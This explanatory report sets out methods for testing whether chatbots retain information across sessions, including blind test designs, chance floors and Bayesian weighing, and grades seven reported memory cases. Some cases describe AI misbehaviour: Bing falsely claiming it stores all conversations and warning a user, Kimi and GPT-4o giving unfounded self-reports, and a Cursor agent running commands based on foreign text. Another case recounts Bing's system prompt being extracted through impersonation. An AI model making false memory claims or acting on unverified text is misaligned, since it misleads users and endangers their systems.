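Natangelo's central requirement is that a commitment made at one time must affect later behaviour beyond what the model could reconstruct from the current prompt. A model that behaves the same way in every new chat because its weights are the same does not meet this standard. The system must also bring up an important fact, such as a food allergy, "without explicit restatement" by the user. That wording rules out a user repeating the allergy but still allows a request for "something safe for me this time", which a blind script would also exclude.

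In a small trial of their method, He and Yu used two pairs of invented histories. Some questions were about nicknames that the character had agreed on in an earlier session, such as Kestrel or Osprey. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 answered none of these correctly when they had only a public profile, and answered all of them correctly in each of the six set-ups that supplied records of the character's history. Each set-up had only four such questions, so this is more a check that the test works than a measurement of the models.

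The positive control did less well across all 22 questions. Even when given the relevant records, GPT-5.6 Sol failed three questions and Claude Opus 5 failed one. In one of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed that its character had attended a conference that never took place.

The test is a good template for scoring and for comparing memory systems, but it assumes that the tester knows what the system stores, because the test program supplies the history. Someone who suspects an undisclosed store in a commercial chatbot needs the other account and the sham session. They should also draw new names, since He and Yu warn that models may later train on published test questions.

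### A version for one person at home

A user running the test alone can't be blind to the name, because she types it herself. She can still keep her knowledge of it out of the later chat by writing the later question before she draws the name, then pasting the question in unchanged. She needs dice and a numbered word list to draw the name, and a chatbot with a memory feature.

1. Choose two projects, such as a compost heap and a shed. Write two questions: "What did I name my compost project? If you aren't sure, give your best guess," and the same for the shed. Check that no saved instruction mentions either project.

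2. Roll the dice to draw a two-word name for each. Write the names on paper, since the chatbot may be able to read a notes app.

3. Open an ordinary chat with memory on. Ask for help with both projects and give the name of the compost project. Never type the name of the shed project, which serves as the sham.

4. The next day, paste the compost question into a new chat that cannot use memory or past chats. Then paste each question into its own new ordinary chat. Save the first reply in each chat and type nothing else.

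5. Mark the replies by the rule set beforehand, and repeat with new projects and names on other days.

If the compost name appears in the ordinary chat but not in the one without memory, and the shed name appears in neither, the compost name almost certainly came from her account. If the compost name also appears in the chat without memory, she should check whether that chat excluded her settings and files. If the shed name appears, she has probably typed it somewhere, because two random words are almost impossible to guess.

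If the ordinary chat does not produce the compost name, the positive control has failed, and she cannot yet conclude anything from the name's absence in the other chat. She should check the memory settings and wait longer before trying again.

She can also ask a friend who hasn't been told the name to paste the compost question into the friend's own account. To measure her own influence, she can then talk freely about the compost heap in a new chat without memory and note whether the name first appears in her messages or the model's.

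## How many correct recalls count as evidence?

A memory test ends with a count of correct answers, and some of them may be lucky guesses. The chance floor is the share of correct answers to expect when no information has come from the earlier session. If the user chose the item herself and the model's guess does not depend on her choice, the floor is

c = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …,

where pᵢ is the probability that she chose item i and qᵢ is the probability that the model answers with it. Drawing the item at random from a long list keeps this floor low. Without a random draw, it can be high, because people and models often favour the same things. If a fifth of gardeners with ponds call their project Heron and the model guesses "Heron" half the time, that name alone makes it right for 10% of them.

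### Answers that models give to almost everyone

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured how often models agree by asking 105 of them the same 96 one-word questions, up to eight times each, with no system prompt.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a tree | Oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | Hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | Rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | Serendipity | 46% |
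| Name a virtue | Honesty | 23% |

On 28 of the 96 questions, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. Even models that avoided the usual answer tended to agree with each other. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The top answer was also the answer that appears most often in ordinary text in only 14 categories, so common sense is a poor way to predict it. A tester therefore has to measure the model's habits by asking the question in chats that never contained the item.

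Models also repeat details across stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and the name Elias in 26.5%. A new story therefore has roughly a one in four chance of containing the name without any memory of earlier sessions, with some variation between models. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels, so a user who sees the name in two separate sessions may well think the model remembered it.

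*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested 20 models in four languages with a wider range of prompts. Two characters picked at random shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. If two stories have two named characters each, there are four possible matches between them, so the expected number of matches is 4 × 0.073, or about 0.29. Telling the models to avoid a list of overused names did not solve the problem, because they began to overuse other names.

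Models also have favourite numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability of each answer when small open models are asked for a random number. In 28 of 33 set-ups with chat-trained models, the favourite from 1 to 10 was 7. The favourite from 1 to 100 was 42 in only 13 of the 33. Google's gemma-3-4b answered 17 with a probability of 99.7% when asked for a number from 1 to 30. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, so large commercial chatbots may have other favourites.

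People also favour certain numbers. Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 from the digits 0 to 9. A model that always guessed 7 would be right for 28.4% of them, nearly three times the 10% expected if people chose evenly. For numbers up to 100, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites an informal survey of 200,000 people who tended to pick numbers such as 7, 37, 73 and 77. GPT-4o-mini most often chose 47, 57, 42 and 73, so 73 is on both lists. A model would be much less likely to guess 50, since the chat-trained models in Ansari's study almost never chose a multiple of 10 from that range.

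Similar phrasing is harder to judge as evidence of memory than a matching name. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models answer open-ended requests with very similar text, sometimes including long identical passages. A critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), objects that the study compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests. Two answers to one request will resemble each other even if they express different ideas. The same problem arises when a user notices that Thursday's reply sounds like Monday's. Comparing Thursday's reply with those other users get to the same message would show how much of the resemblance comes from the request.

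A model can also guess facts from a user's age, job or topic. If a user asks about a drip line in July, the model could reasonably guess that she grows tomatoes. If she says she has just retired from teaching, it could reasonably guess that she has grandchildren.

### High scores with no memory at all

Researchers who build memory benchmarks sometimes measure a baseline by asking the model the questions without any history. This baseline can be well above chance. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on PERMA, a benchmark about users' preferences in which each question has eight possible answers, so random guessing would score 12.5%. On the noisy version with questions that span several subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 54.60% with no history and 65.47% with the correct stored information in the prompt.

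The high floor probably comes from how the options were made. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses every combination of three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer completes the task, whether it fits the user's preferences and whether it sounds confident. A model can judge the first and third without knowing anything about the user. That leaves two of the eight options, and guessing between them gives 50%. To control for models doing well without memory, Liu and colleagues placed some questions before any relevant conversation.

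A memory system that scored 60% on this version would therefore have recalled much less than 60% of what it needed. Suppose it supplies the answer to a share k of the questions and the model guesses the rest at the floor rate g. The raw score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g) = (0.60 − 0.546)/(1 − 0.546) ≈ 0.12.

On this estimate, memory supplied the answer to about one question in eight. The 5.4-point gain over the floor is about half the 10.9 points that the correct stored information added. The score with that information is not an upper limit, since Qwen3-8B scored 69.95% with the full history in its context. Zhao and colleagues note that the stored information depends on how much detail the benchmark's annotations include.

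The formula also assumes that memory never makes an answer worse, but it sometimes does. On the same questions, three common memory retrieval methods scored between 40% and 48%, below the score with no history. Anyone who compared those scores with 12.5% would have concluded that the memories were helping.

The floor also differs from model to model. These are averages over three versions of the questions that span several subjects:

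| Model | No history | Full history in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.63% | 84.34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.60% | 70.67% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.97% | 73.39% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 74.47% | 77.56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.11% | 74.38% |

A score of 60% would be 24 points above the floor for the model in the top row and 24 points below it for the model in the bottom row. The bottom-row model scored lower with the history than without it, perhaps because the long text interfered with its answers.

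Better questions can lower the score a model gets without access to the material being tested. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about first-person video, Qwen3-8B answered 23.8% of 1,017 questions correctly when given only the questions and their four options, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), every model scored below 3% on 1,000 questions about users whose conversations it had no access to.

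### Calculating the odds of a lucky score

Once the tester knows the floor, the binomial formula gives the probability of reaching a score by luck. For n independent trials with floor c, the probability of at least k hits is

P(at least k hits) = Σ C(n, j) · cʲ · (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from j = k to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trials are the hits.

Suppose a computer draws one of 16 words with equal probability for each of 24 trials. The floor is 1/16, so guessing produces 24 × 1/16 = 1.5 hits on average. The probability of exactly five hits is 42,504 × (1/16)⁵ × (15/16)¹⁹, or about 1.2%, and the probability of five or more is 1.5%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the floor is really 1/4, for example because the user picked the words and shares the model's tastes.

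| Hits in 24 trials | Probability by luck, floor 1/16 | Probability by luck, floor 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 19% | 96% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 88% |
| 5 or more | 1.5% | 75% |
| 6 or more | 0.3% | 58% |
| 12 or more | Below 0.001% | 0.7% |

In the middle column, six hits are good evidence against guessing, but in the last column they are no evidence. The tester should choose the required score before starting. A 1% limit requires six hits with the lower floor and twelve with the higher one. Gu and colleagues used a far stricter limit in their cache audits, but they could collect hundreds of timings automatically.

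A long random code needs fewer trials. There are a million possible six-digit codes, so the chance of guessing the right one on the first try is one in a million. A single success is much stronger evidence against guessing than six hits out of 24 in the word test. But a match rules out only luck. If the operator pasted the code into the later chat by mistake, the model would get it right every time.

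### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose instead that a tester plants six-digit codes in 60 independent trials and gets no hits. A true recall rate of r would produce this result with probability (1 − r)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If a system never recalls the code in 60 trials, it could still recall it about one time in 20. When something never happens in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n, which is 5% for 60 trials and 1% for 300. To rule out a fault that affects one chat in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without seeing it.

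The 4.9% limit applies to successful recall in the test, and memory may be active more often than that. If the same procedure detects a known memory feature in 86% of runs, a hidden store of the same kind could be active in up to 0.049/0.86, or about 6%, of chats. If it detects the known feature in only 10% of runs, the hidden store could be active in up to 49% of chats.

A model with no memory that guesses among 16 possible words would average 3.75 hits in 60 trials and would get none only about 2% of the time. A score of zero may therefore mean that the model refused to guess, so the tester should read the replies before treating the score as evidence.

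### Why striking cases are common

If a million people each think of a number from 1 to 100 and a model has a 1% chance of guessing it, about 10,000 of them will see a correct answer. Some of them will post it, while few of the other 990,000 will post a miss. If everyone plays three times with new numbers, about 100 people will see hits in their first two games, and one person will probably see three in a row. That person's streak is excellent evidence of memory if the binomial formula is applied to their games alone, but not if all million players are counted.

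New trials solve this problem. The person can draw new numbers with dice and decide in advance how many times to play. The old hits are the reason for running the test, so they don't count towards its result.

Repeated attempts have the same effect on a smaller scale. With 16 possible words, a user who presses the "regenerate" button until she has seen five independent guesses has a 28% chance of at least one hit, because

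1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.28.

If a model has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly each time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 11 independent guesses is just over half. If the user saves only the successful reply, a reader will see what looks like a 1 in 16 event. The user should count every attempt or accept only the first answer.

Loose scoring can also create hits after the fact. *EnSIMem* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that grades answers on LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations. Under these instructions, the model should grade generously and count a longer answer as correct "when it touches the same topic" as the expected one. By that rule, a long reply about naming projects after wildlife might count as recalling "Heron". People who want a chatbot to remember them can easily score as generously. If a reply contains ten vague remarks and each has a 20% chance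 of fitting the user, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Partial matches with a code are also weaker evidence than they look, since a random guess gets at least four of the six digits right about once in 800 attempts.

To test vague details, a user can give a blind scorer her notes from Monday, shuffled among four other people's sets of notes, and ask which set best fits the reply. The scorer would pick hers 20% of the time by chance, however vague the reply is.

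Even with a fixed rule, grading by a model is somewhat noisy. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, had the same judging model grade 500 unchanged answers a second time. Three verdicts changed, and the total fell from 479 to 478. That difference hardly matters for a score of 479, but a single mistaken verdict would change a score of zero to one. Having a program check for an exact match removes this noise.

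### Trials that share an account

The binomial formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a tester draws one word at random from a list of 16, plants it once and asks for it in 24 new chats on the same account. If the model has no memory but always guesses "lantern", the tester will get either 24 hits or none, depending on that single draw. The 24 answers therefore amount to one trial, and the probability of a perfect score by luck is 1 in 16, whereas the formula would give less than 1 in 10²⁸.

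A shared account can also carry a hint, a false note or a setting from one chat to the next. If n trials are divided equally among accounts, with m trials on each, a common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same account. With six accounts, ten trials on each and a correlation of 0.5, 60 trials are worth about 11. If none produces a hit, the upper limit on the recall rate is about 24% instead of 5%. If all ten trials on an account always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent results and the limit rises to 39%. Using more accounts therefore helps more than asking the same account more often.

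### Weighing a single recall

A low probability of guessing doesn't make memory likely, because the user may have carried the information. Bayes' rule compares all three explanations:

p(H | recall) = p(H) · p(recall | H) / Σ p(H′) · p(recall | H′),

where H is one explanation and the sum runs over all of them. The explanations here are that the information persisted, that nothing persisted but the user's text contained a clue, and that neither happened, so the model guessed.

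Suppose the gardener has turned memory off, types freely in a new chat and gets a reply that mentions Heron. Assume that, before she reads the reply, the probabilities are 2% for persistence, 20% for user-carried context and 78% for guessing. Assume also that the model would name the project 80% of the time if the information had persisted, 30% of the time with a clue from her and 2% of the time by guessing. Multiplying each explanation's probability by its naming rate gives 0.016, 0.060 and 0.0156. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0916, makes user-carried context the most likely explanation at 66%, with persistence and guessing at 17% each.

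The table repeats the calculation for other situations, and all the starting figures are assumptions. "Copper Walrus" is a random two-word name with a 1 in 60 million chance of being guessed. With a blind script, the assumed chance that a clue slipped in falls to 0.1%.

| Situation | Before the reply: persistence, clue, neither | After the reply: persistence, clue, guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron", memory off, user types freely | 2%, 20%, 78% | 17%, 66%, 17% |
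| "Heron", memory on, user types freely | 60%, 20%, 20% | 88%, 11%, 1% |
| "Copper Walrus", memory off, user types freely | 2%, 20%, 78% | 21%, 79%, almost 0% |
| "Copper Walrus", memory off, blind script | 2%, 0.1%, 97.9% | 98%, 2%, almost 0% |

The random name practically eliminates guessing, but it raises the probability of persistence only from 17% to 21%, because most of the remaining probability is that the user gave the model clues. The blind script changes the probability of persistence more than the random name does.

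The first row depends heavily on its assumptions. If persistence starts at 10% instead of 2%, and guessing is reduced to 70%, persistence ends at 52% and becomes the leading explanation. The last row is less sensitive, since persistence ends at 84% even if it starts at only 0.2%.

These figures apply to a chat chosen before anyone knew the reply, not to a post that became popular because the reply was striking. Among millions of users, someone would almost certainly post such a reply even if the product had no hidden memory. The post is therefore about as likely without hidden memory as with it, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability that hidden memory exists.

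## What did reported cases of impossible memory turn out to be?

The seven cases below, which date from 2023 to 2026, can show what the ordinary causes look like to a user and what the user would have had to save to tell them apart. We can't use them to estimate how often chatbots remember things they shouldn't, because people post a chatbot's reply when it startles them. A case is "explained" if the published evidence identifies the route, "probably explained" if the evidence favours one route but outsiders can't check the record behind it, and "undecided" if several routes still fit.

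### A ChatGPT persona that seemed to know its user

In July 2025, a ChatGPT user reported on the discussion site LessWrong that a new chat had recognised him and referred correctly to an article they had written together. He said the chat had no earlier prompt, no added context and no personalisation. The moderators rejected the post for its quality, its apparent reliance on AI-written text and signs that a sycophantic model had misled him. None of these reasons explains the chat's replies.

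A longer account, *Reflected into Being* (Safronov, 2025), quotes some of the prompts. In one new chat, Safronov typed "Do you remember me?" and ChatGPT answered, "Yes. We wrote together." In another, he typed "Elio, who is Denis?" and added the alchemical symbol for fire. Denis is Safronov's first name, and Elio was the chatbot's name in earlier chats. ChatGPT replied that he had used a name only Denis knew, and called him "flame".

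The first reply is a vague yes to a leading question. Most of the second can be explained without memory, since the prompt contained both names and the symbol stands for fire. But Safronov also reports that ChatGPT recalled the article's title and that he had corrected it about the title in an earlier chat. Neither detail is in the prompts he quotes, so these two are the real evidence that something carried over.

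ChatGPT already had a feature that could have carried them between sessions. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations on 10 April 2025, and a lighter version started reaching free users on 3 June. Safronov doesn't say whether memory was on or what his custom instructions contained. If the article was already online, a web search could also have found it.

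When Safronov tried the same cues on GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, none of them recognised him, which he took as a sign of something special in GPT-4. ChatGPT's memory would produce much the same pattern, because Anthropic's and Google's chatbots can't read it. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, so either he tested it more than a year before the reported recall or the label is wrong. As another control, he suggests asking "Do you remember me?" to a model the user has never spoken to. In his own trials, such models "usually" did not claim to recognise him, which implies that some did.

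He advises people replicating the test to type a nickname or emoji from an earlier chat and see whether the model responds as if it knows it. This wouldn't settle the question, because the user has brought the cue back and a model can respond as if it knows the cue without remembering it. Testers should ask for something that the cue doesn't contain.

The website of Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, has a copy of the paper pasted below a note in Russian. The note asks the reader not to analyse or check anything, but to respond if something stirs inside. The text after the paper is apparently Kimi's answer, although the page has lost its speaker labels. In it, the speaker says in Russian that it remembers and that the user called it Elio. Kimi would have needed no memory of Elio to write this, because it had just received thousands of words about him.

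ChatGPT's memory is the most likely source of the article's title, but the case is undecided because the settings that would confirm this are missing. Safronov shared a link to the session, but such links show only the messages, not the notes or instructions ChatGPT received with them. He could have settled the matter by asking "What is the title of the article we wrote?" several times in a temporary chat, with custom instructions cleared and web search off, and then in an ordinary chat. If the title had appeared only in the ordinary chat, that would have pointed to his account as the source.

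### A name that Gemini produced through another app

A consumer memory feature is a less likely explanation when someone uses an API. In September 2025, a developer reported in the thread *Gemini API Privacy Concern*, on Google's forum for AI developers, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written their English name about 7,000 tokens into a conversation. The developer was using Lobe-Chat, an open-source chat app, with no system prompt and no earlier conversation, and had searched the conversation by hand and found no earlier mention of the name.

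The developer was also struck that Gemini had shown extended thinking before every other reply but not before this one. The report lists a thinking budget of −1, which lets Gemini 2.5 decide how much to reason each time. A direct answer is therefore normal and doesn't suggest the reply came from somewhere else.

The rest is hard to assess because the developer published neither the conversation nor the reply. Seven thousand tokens are roughly 5,000 English words. If they included code or error messages, the developer could easily have missed a name in a file path, but the developer didn't say what the conversation was about. Searching the visible chat also can't rule out text that Lobe-Chat added to the request, such as a profile name. The only answer in the thread directed the developer to Google's documentation on data use.

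The report also omits the name and how Gemini used it. Coincidence would be a good explanation if Gemini put a common name into an example, since models reuse a small stock of names, but a poor one if it greeted the developer by a rare name.

ChatGPT users had made a similar complaint that spring. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) reported that the chatbot was calling people by names they had never told it. ChatGPT can get the name from the user's account, but applying that explanation to the Gemini case would require evidence that Lobe-Chat or the API added account details to the request.

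The case is undecided because the raw request is missing. The developer could have recorded it with a logging proxy, like the one Fraile Navarro used, and searched it for the name in every spelling and script. Finding the name there would have settled the case. If it wasn't there, the developer could have sent the identical request many times with another person's API key. If the name kept appearing, the model was guessing it from the conversation. If it appeared only with the developer's key, it may well have come from the account.

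### Blurred cars that GPT-4o still recognised

Another experiment reported on LessWrong did not find that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 remembered pictures across conversations, though it is sometimes retold as evidence that they did. Its author had read that human eyes see sharply only at the centre of vision, and wrote a script that blurred 30 CAPTCHA pictures in a similar way. Every picture contained a car, but its position varied.

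The author first asked GPT-4o, "Do you see a car in this?" That seemed too leading, so the author changed the question to "What do you see in this image?" In the ongoing conversation, GPT-4o kept finding the car no matter how blurred the image was. In a fresh conversation it struggled, and once called a staircase a dessert, though in the ongoing conversation it had correctly described the same scene as a staircase with a car. Claude 3.7 gave steadier answers in both kinds of conversation, even after the author had mentioned cars.

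The conversations were separate, and the advantage disappeared in the new one, which is the opposite of what memory across sessions would produce. The older conversation still contained the word "car" and the earlier pictures and answers, and the model received all of it again with each new picture. That context explains the apparent persistence without any memory between chats.

The experiment can't show how well GPT-4o recognized the cars, because "car" was the right answer every time. A model that ignored the image and always said "car" would have scored 100%. Mixing in pictures without cars, in random order, would have shown whether the earlier messages improved GPT-4o's recognition or only its guesses.

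When the author asked GPT-4o whether it was using earlier context, it answered no. After the author pointed out the difference between the conversations, it answered that the context had helped. The author took the second answer as an admission, but it may only have repeated what the author had just pointed out. The comparison with a fresh conversation is much better evidence than either answer.

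### What Bing Chat knew about Marvin von Hagen

In February 2023, Microsoft began opening its Bing chatbot to users. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got it to print its confidential instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer, then tweeted about them. He later told Bing his name and asked what it knew about him, in an exchange that became famous. Bing gave his university and his number of Twitter followers (503), called him a threat to its security and told him not to hack it again. Someone who saw only the warning could easily have concluded that Bing remembered the hack.

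The reply shows that Bing got its information from a search. The copy in Willison's *Bing* (2023) opens with the status lines "Searching for: Marvin von Hagen" and "Searching for: Bing Chat". Bing also referred to von Hagen's recent tweets about the document. The model's weights are not a plausible source, because the tweets were only days old and the leaked instructions said the model's knowledge ended in 2021.

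Von Hagen gave his name, and Bing found the rest through a web search. Information from the earlier session reached the later one only because he had published it, so this case does not count as persistence as defined here. A stranger typing the same introduction could confirm this explanation. Bing had only the message to identify the user as von Hagen, so the stranger should have received much the same warning.

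A chatbot with web search can seem to remember any conversation that people discuss online. This is most likely with famous exchanges, because users post them and journalists write about them. A tester who publishes a planted item halfway through an experiment creates the same problem.

In another exchange that week, Bing claimed a memory it didn't have. A Reddit user, yaosio, asked whether Bing could remember their previous conversation. Bing replied that it stored all its conversations and offered to recall the last one, then displayed an empty box. When yaosio pointed this out, Bing asked what they had discussed. If yaosio had answered, Bing's next message could have looked like a recovered memory. Instead, yaosio told Bing that it had been designed to remember nothing between sessions, and Bing agreed with that too. The evidence is a set of screenshots, which Willison was reasonably confident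 were genuine.

### Strangers' chats in a ChatGPT account

In a January 2024 case, the apparent memory was in the user's chat history rather than in a reply. Chase Whiteside had asked ChatGPT for clever names for colours, and when he returned after a short break, his history included conversations he had not written. One contained usernames and passwords for a pharmacy's prescription system. Others involved an unpublished research proposal, a presentation and a computer program, and seemed to come from different people.

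A ChatGPT user sent Ars Technica screenshots and a link to one full conversation, and the site first reported that ChatGPT was leaking private chats. A leak was a reasonable suspicion because a fault in March 2023 had shown users the titles of other people's chats. But the same chats would also have appeared in his history if strangers had been using his account. Login records can show whether intruders created the chats in his account or a leak exposed chats from other accounts.

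OpenAI found that the conversations had come from Sri Lanka, at about the same time as successful logins there. Whiteside said he logged in from Brooklyn. In Ars Technica's updated story, *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024), a company representative said the activity fitted a known pattern in which someone adds stolen accounts to a pool that gives many people free access. That would also explain the mixture of authors. In a statement to Android Authority (2024), OpenAI called the original reporting inaccurate and said that someone had compromised the account's login details.

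Whiteside doubted this because his password had nine characters of several kinds and he had used it elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. His doubt is understandable but weak as evidence, because a strong password can still be stolen and he had used this one for two accounts. He also objected that the chats had appeared all at once, but that might happen under either explanation if the page had not refreshed since the previous night.

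OpenAI's account is probably right, since it fits the details better than a leak does, but it rests on records that only the company could see. Ars Technica pointed out that ChatGPT did not then offer users two-factor authentication or a list of recent logins. A list showing the time and location of each login would have let Whiteside check the explanation himself against the times of the unfamiliar chats.

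### Other people's projects in Cursor

Two reports from 2026 concern Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can read files and run commands. The two cases look almost identical to the user, but the company behind Cursor investigated only one far enough to publish a result.

In the spring, a Windows user asked Cursor about a serial port fault. The reply contained file paths from a Mac, terminal output and error messages from an unfamiliar project. The agent then tried to act on some of this text by running commands on the user's computer. In the thread *Cross-session content leakage*, the user suspected that another customer's session had leaked into the reply. The user also posted the request ID, which lets Cursor find the exact request in its logs.

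Cursor's staff first answered that the model had invented everything, but the user was not convinced. The staff then traced the request and reported that the session had run on a single host, under a single user, with no other sessions mixed in. Every unfamiliar path had returned an error such as "File not found", they said, and they argued that a real leak would have pointed to real files.

The second argument doesn't work. The agent was looking for the files on the user's own computer, where a stranger's files would be missing whether the path was real or invented. In the notation used earlier for self-reports, the ratio

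p(file not found | leaked path) / p(file not found | invented path)

is close to 1, so the errors say almost nothing about the source. The trace is the useful evidence. It makes a mix-up inside Cursor unlikely, though a fault at the company that supplied the model might not show up in Cursor's own records. The user also mentioned having another AI coding program open in the same folder for about two hours, which nobody in the thread followed up. Invention by the model is the best explanation, and the case is probably explained.

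In July, canardleteer reported the reverse in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*. An English-speaking user with a Rust project on Linux saw the agent switch to a Chinese-language web project in a Mac folder belonging to someone called "pcy". Before seeing the conversation ID, Cursor's staff said the model had made it up. They later stood by this, explaining that models can produce very specific names and paths.

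When the user asked about it, the agent argued that the details were unlikely to be invented because the username was specific, the product story was coherent, and several unrelated folders had appeared at once. This argument is a self-report and has the same weakness as other self-reports. Detail isn't a reliable sign of a leak, since models invent detailed people and places whenever someone asks for a story.

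The log of tool calls is more informative. The agent was editing and testing the Rust project when, without a new message from the user, it tried to read a file in pcy's folder. It had not searched the web before this, and its only earlier text search had covered the user's own project. The path therefore first appeared in a tool call that the agent wrote, not in a tool's output. It didn't come from a stray search result, but it could have come from foreign text in the part of the context that the user couldn't see.

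Staff filed a ticket but posted no result, so the case is undecided. The complete input to the call in which pcy's path first appears would show whether the model received the path or produced it, possibly from its training data. Cursor could also search its records from that day for the unfamiliar project's name. Finding the same folder in another customer's session would be very strong evidence of a leak. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence against one, because customers can use a privacy mode that may limit what the company keeps.

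*Foreign code in agent response* is a third user's report from that month. Staff checked the session's logs and found that the whole chat belonged to that user's account. They described the extra code as generic templates for two common web tools. Generic code is easier to attribute to the model than a named stranger's folder, so this result can't settle canardleteer's case.

### What the cases have in common

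None of the seven public records includes the full input to the model. Whiteside's question was who had used the account, and the record that would answer it is also missing. The Bing record came closest to complete because Bing displayed its search queries, but not the results. In the other cases, people saved what they could see, usually the reply and sometimes their own messages.

Most of the people who reported these cases also relied on a description of the system instead of measuring what it did. Safronov relied on the statement that GPT-4 is stateless, and the Gemini user relied on having set no system prompt. Either could be true even if the product or the app added text to the prompt. The companies' replies have a similar weakness when a company explains a case before examining it, as Cursor did in July.

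The same grades apply to cases described earlier. The March 2023 fault is explained, because OpenAI published its cause. The pelican sign and the Alembic remark are probably explained by memory features. Piper's name is probably explained by the model's weights, since her controls removed most other sources.

| Case | Best account of the source | Grade | Record that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
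| ChatGPT persona, 2025 | Memory feature, saved instructions or web search, with cues from the user | Undecided | Memory settings and the text added to the chat |
| Gemini and the developer's name, 2025 | Text in the request, or a guess | Undecided | Raw API request |
| Blurred cars | Earlier messages in the same conversation | Explained | Full transcripts, with some pictures that had no car |
| Bing and von Hagen, 2023 | Web search for a name he supplied | Explained | Search results that Bing received |
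| Strangers' chats in ChatGPT, 2024 | Intruders using the account | Probably explained | Login history that the user could read |
| Cursor, spring 2026 | Invention by the model | Probably explained | Published trace with the full input |
| Cursor, July 2026 | Invention by the model, or text from another session | Undecided | Full input to the call that first used the path |
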